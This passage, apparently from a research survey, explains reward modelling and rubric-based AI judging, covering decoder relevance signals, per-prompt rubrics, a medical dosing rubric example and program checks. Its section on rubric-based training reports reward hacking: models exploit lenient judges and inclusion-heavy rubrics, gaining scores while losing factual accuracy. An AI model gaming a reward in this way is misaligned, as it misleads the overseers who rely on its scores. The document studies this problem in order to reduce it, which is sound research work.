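This repair fits the audited model best, because a rewrite can change 14 pens to 16 and nothing else. But it depends on the language model that writes the pairs. If that model misses an important quality or introduces a mistake while "improving" an answer, the reward model learns from a bad label. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the pairs. When a smaller open model wrote them instead, average accuracy was 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

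### Predicting the question from the answer

If an answer addresses its question, a reader should be able to guess roughly what the question was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a simple decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from features of an answer. The four answers differ in style but share a prompt, which pushes the decoder to ignore style.

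The decoder's error $s$ is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one, so a lower $s$ means a closer fit. The researchers add it to the usual loss for a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r+k(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ sets the strength of the signal. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the pair has more influence on training. For two answers with equal rewards, a term of −1 raises the training signal from 0.5 to 0.73, and a term of +1 lowers it to 0.27.

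With the new signal, a 9-billion-parameter reward model ranked 86.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, up from 83.2% and compared with 85.9% for RRM. For a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did slightly better, with 75.5% against 74.5%. The new signal also reduced the larger model's preference for long answers. Given a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary model chose the short one 25% of the time, while the retrained model chose it 48% of the time.

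The decoder measures relevance, not correctness. It ranked the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it ranked the answer people preferred above the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward on-topic but wrong answers. The decoder would recover nearly the same question from an answer with 16 pens as from one with 14, so this repair probably wouldn't help the audited model either.

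### Side effects on safety and reasoning

Three of the four teams retrained reward models with both RRM and a newer method. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in percentage points, for models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, next to the original RRM results.

| Study | RRM, safety | RRM, reasoning | Newer method, safety | Newer method, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +5.4 | −4.0 | – | – |
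| Mao and colleagues | +8 | +4 | +14 | +11 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | −2.8 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | −8.8 | +8.5 | −1.5 | +7.0 |

RRM's effects changed direction between studies, so a developer can't assume that a gain on one kind of question will carry over to a new dataset. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a type of reward model that has no built-in way to handle ties, which may explain part of their result.

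Refusals may be another cause. A polite refusal is a good response to many harmful requests, but RRM treats a refusal taken from another prompt as worse than a harmful answer written for that prompt. The decoder has a similar problem, since a refusal may reveal little about the request. Lu and colleagues turned off their signal for the most extreme 7% of pairs, and accuracy on safety still fell slightly.

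Planted errors of a kind unfamiliar to the model test all four repairs better than RewardBench or the swapped-question test. Higher accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show that a model has started to check reasoning. Passing the swapped-question test is weaker evidence after training on swapped questions, because the model may have learned only to handle that format.

### One rubric for each prompt or one for all

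A rubric is a list of separate grading criteria, often with weights. Developers who use AI judges must now choose, as ETS did with e-rater, between a generic scorer and a separate one for each prompt. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), recent work increasingly uses rubrics written for a single prompt, often by a language model.

Such a rubric is an answer template, but anyone can read it and object to a criterion, whereas a reward model's template is hidden among billions of parameters. However, somebody has to write a new rubric for every prompt.

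Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used these rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 criteria on average. In one version, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

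Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric applied to an invented answer that recommends giving all 780 mEq at once.

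| Criterion | Weight | Does the dangerous answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the total | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows that the total is 780, then notes the lower safe dose | 0.7 | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
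| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

A strict judge gives this answer 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. A judge that accepts the half-met criterion gives it 0.45. A doctor who read the rubric could see the problem and add a rule that a dangerous dose scores zero.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that doctors wrote rubrics for, models trained with different rewards scored as follows:

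| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

HealthBench grades by rubric, which may favour models trained with rubrics. But in the main experiments, that training also helped on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

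In *ARES* (2026), question-specific rubrics were better on average, but a general rubric was better on HealthBench and on a writing benchmark. Similarly, in the e-rater comparison, information about the prompt helped most when good answers had specific points in common. Judging general qualities may be enough for broad writing tasks, but the conflicting results on HealthBench show that the details of the rubrics and training matter too.

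A rubric can also be specific about the wrong things. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that a rubric written by a language model that sees only the question may require superficial details and miss the differences between the actual answers. A developer can reduce this problem by trying a draft rubric on several good answers that take different approaches.

### When a model learns to satisfy the rubric

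*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can exploit a rubric. The judge may wrongly accept that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

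Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, credited the answer with claims it never made, or accepted a statement that was only roughly on the right subject. A developer can make the first mistake less likely by splitting a two-part criterion, such as the one about the 780 total and the lower safe dose, into two separate criteria.

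Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubrics. After training with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a 7-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

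The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong, so a model can gain by adding more claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel could share some of the judges' weaknesses.

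The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

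In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of required points from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. A revised kind of rubric recovered only part of that loss, bringing appropriateness back to 36.8. The untrained model's 54.1 is an inflated target, however, because the model earned it with cautious answers that missed most of the requirements.

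### Judging by an unfamiliar rubric

Writing a new rubric for each prompt helps only if the judge can apply it. *When Rubrics Change* tested this on 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. People had marked every essay on six rubrics, two for each of three critical-thinking skills. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rubrics for two skills, then tested it on new essays with the rubrics for the third.

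The main measure was macro F1, which weights the five possible marks equally. The model scored 0.353, and 0.403 when it also learned to rate six general traits, such as how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. Without the traits, it scored 0.431 when the training data included human marks for the test essays on the other rubrics. GPT-5, which had no training on this task, scored 0.450 and gave the exact human mark 53% of the time.

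Even the strongest judge therefore often disagreed with the human marks on an unfamiliar rubric. The general traits helped most when both the essays and the rubric were new, perhaps because they describe parts of an argument that several rubrics cover. But the test used one dataset with only six rubrics, and nobody had checked the trait labels, which came from another language model.

Narrower criteria may be easier to apply. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), 15 open language models graded 631 German answers in economics and medicine on 103 criteria. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and instructions kept or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of the criteria. The researchers picked the best of 523 combinations after seeing the results, so it may do worse on new answers. They still recommend checking a judge against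 human marks.

### Checks that a program can do

A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion, for example by comparing a final number with the answer key, running code on test cases or checking a formal proof. Confident wording doesn't affect these checks, and a program that does the calculation doesn't rely on recalling a famous result.

Running code to check it is only as reliable as the test cases. Suppose a model is asked for a function that computes the area of a rectangle, but writes one that adds up the four sides. The function passes a test with sides of 3 and 6, where the area and perimeter are both 18, and one with sides of 4 and 4, where both are 16. It fails with sides of 4 and 6, returning 20 instead of 24. Hidden, randomly generated tests make it harder to pass by luck or by memorizing the expected outputs.

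A formal proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the system's rules. This removes most of the doubt about the reasoning, but somebody still has to translate the question into formal language. If the translation has 16 pens instead of 14, the checker will correctly accept a proof that the total is 53 dollars. The verifier in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* checks for such mismatches, but it is a language model and can be wrong. Trained proof verifiers such as DeepSeek's avoid the translation by reading proofs in ordinary language, but they can miss a false step that a formal checker would reject.

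| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the result with a key | The final answer matches | Wrong reasoning, or an error in the key |
| Running code on tests | The code works on those inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Checking a formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that doesn't match the question |
| Judging by a rubric | The judge thinks the answer meets the listed criteria | The judge's errors and anything the rubric leaves out |

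Many tasks need more than one of these. For tasks that combine images and text, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check the criteria that have a definite answer and an AI judge for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. It also cites rubrics that penalize bad steps in mathematical solutions that a check of the final answer would accept.

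A program can't determine whether an essay is persuasive or an explanation is clear, and it can check only parts of medical advice. It can confirm that the formula gives 780 for the patient's total bicarbonate need, but deciding how much to give in the first four hours takes medical judgment.
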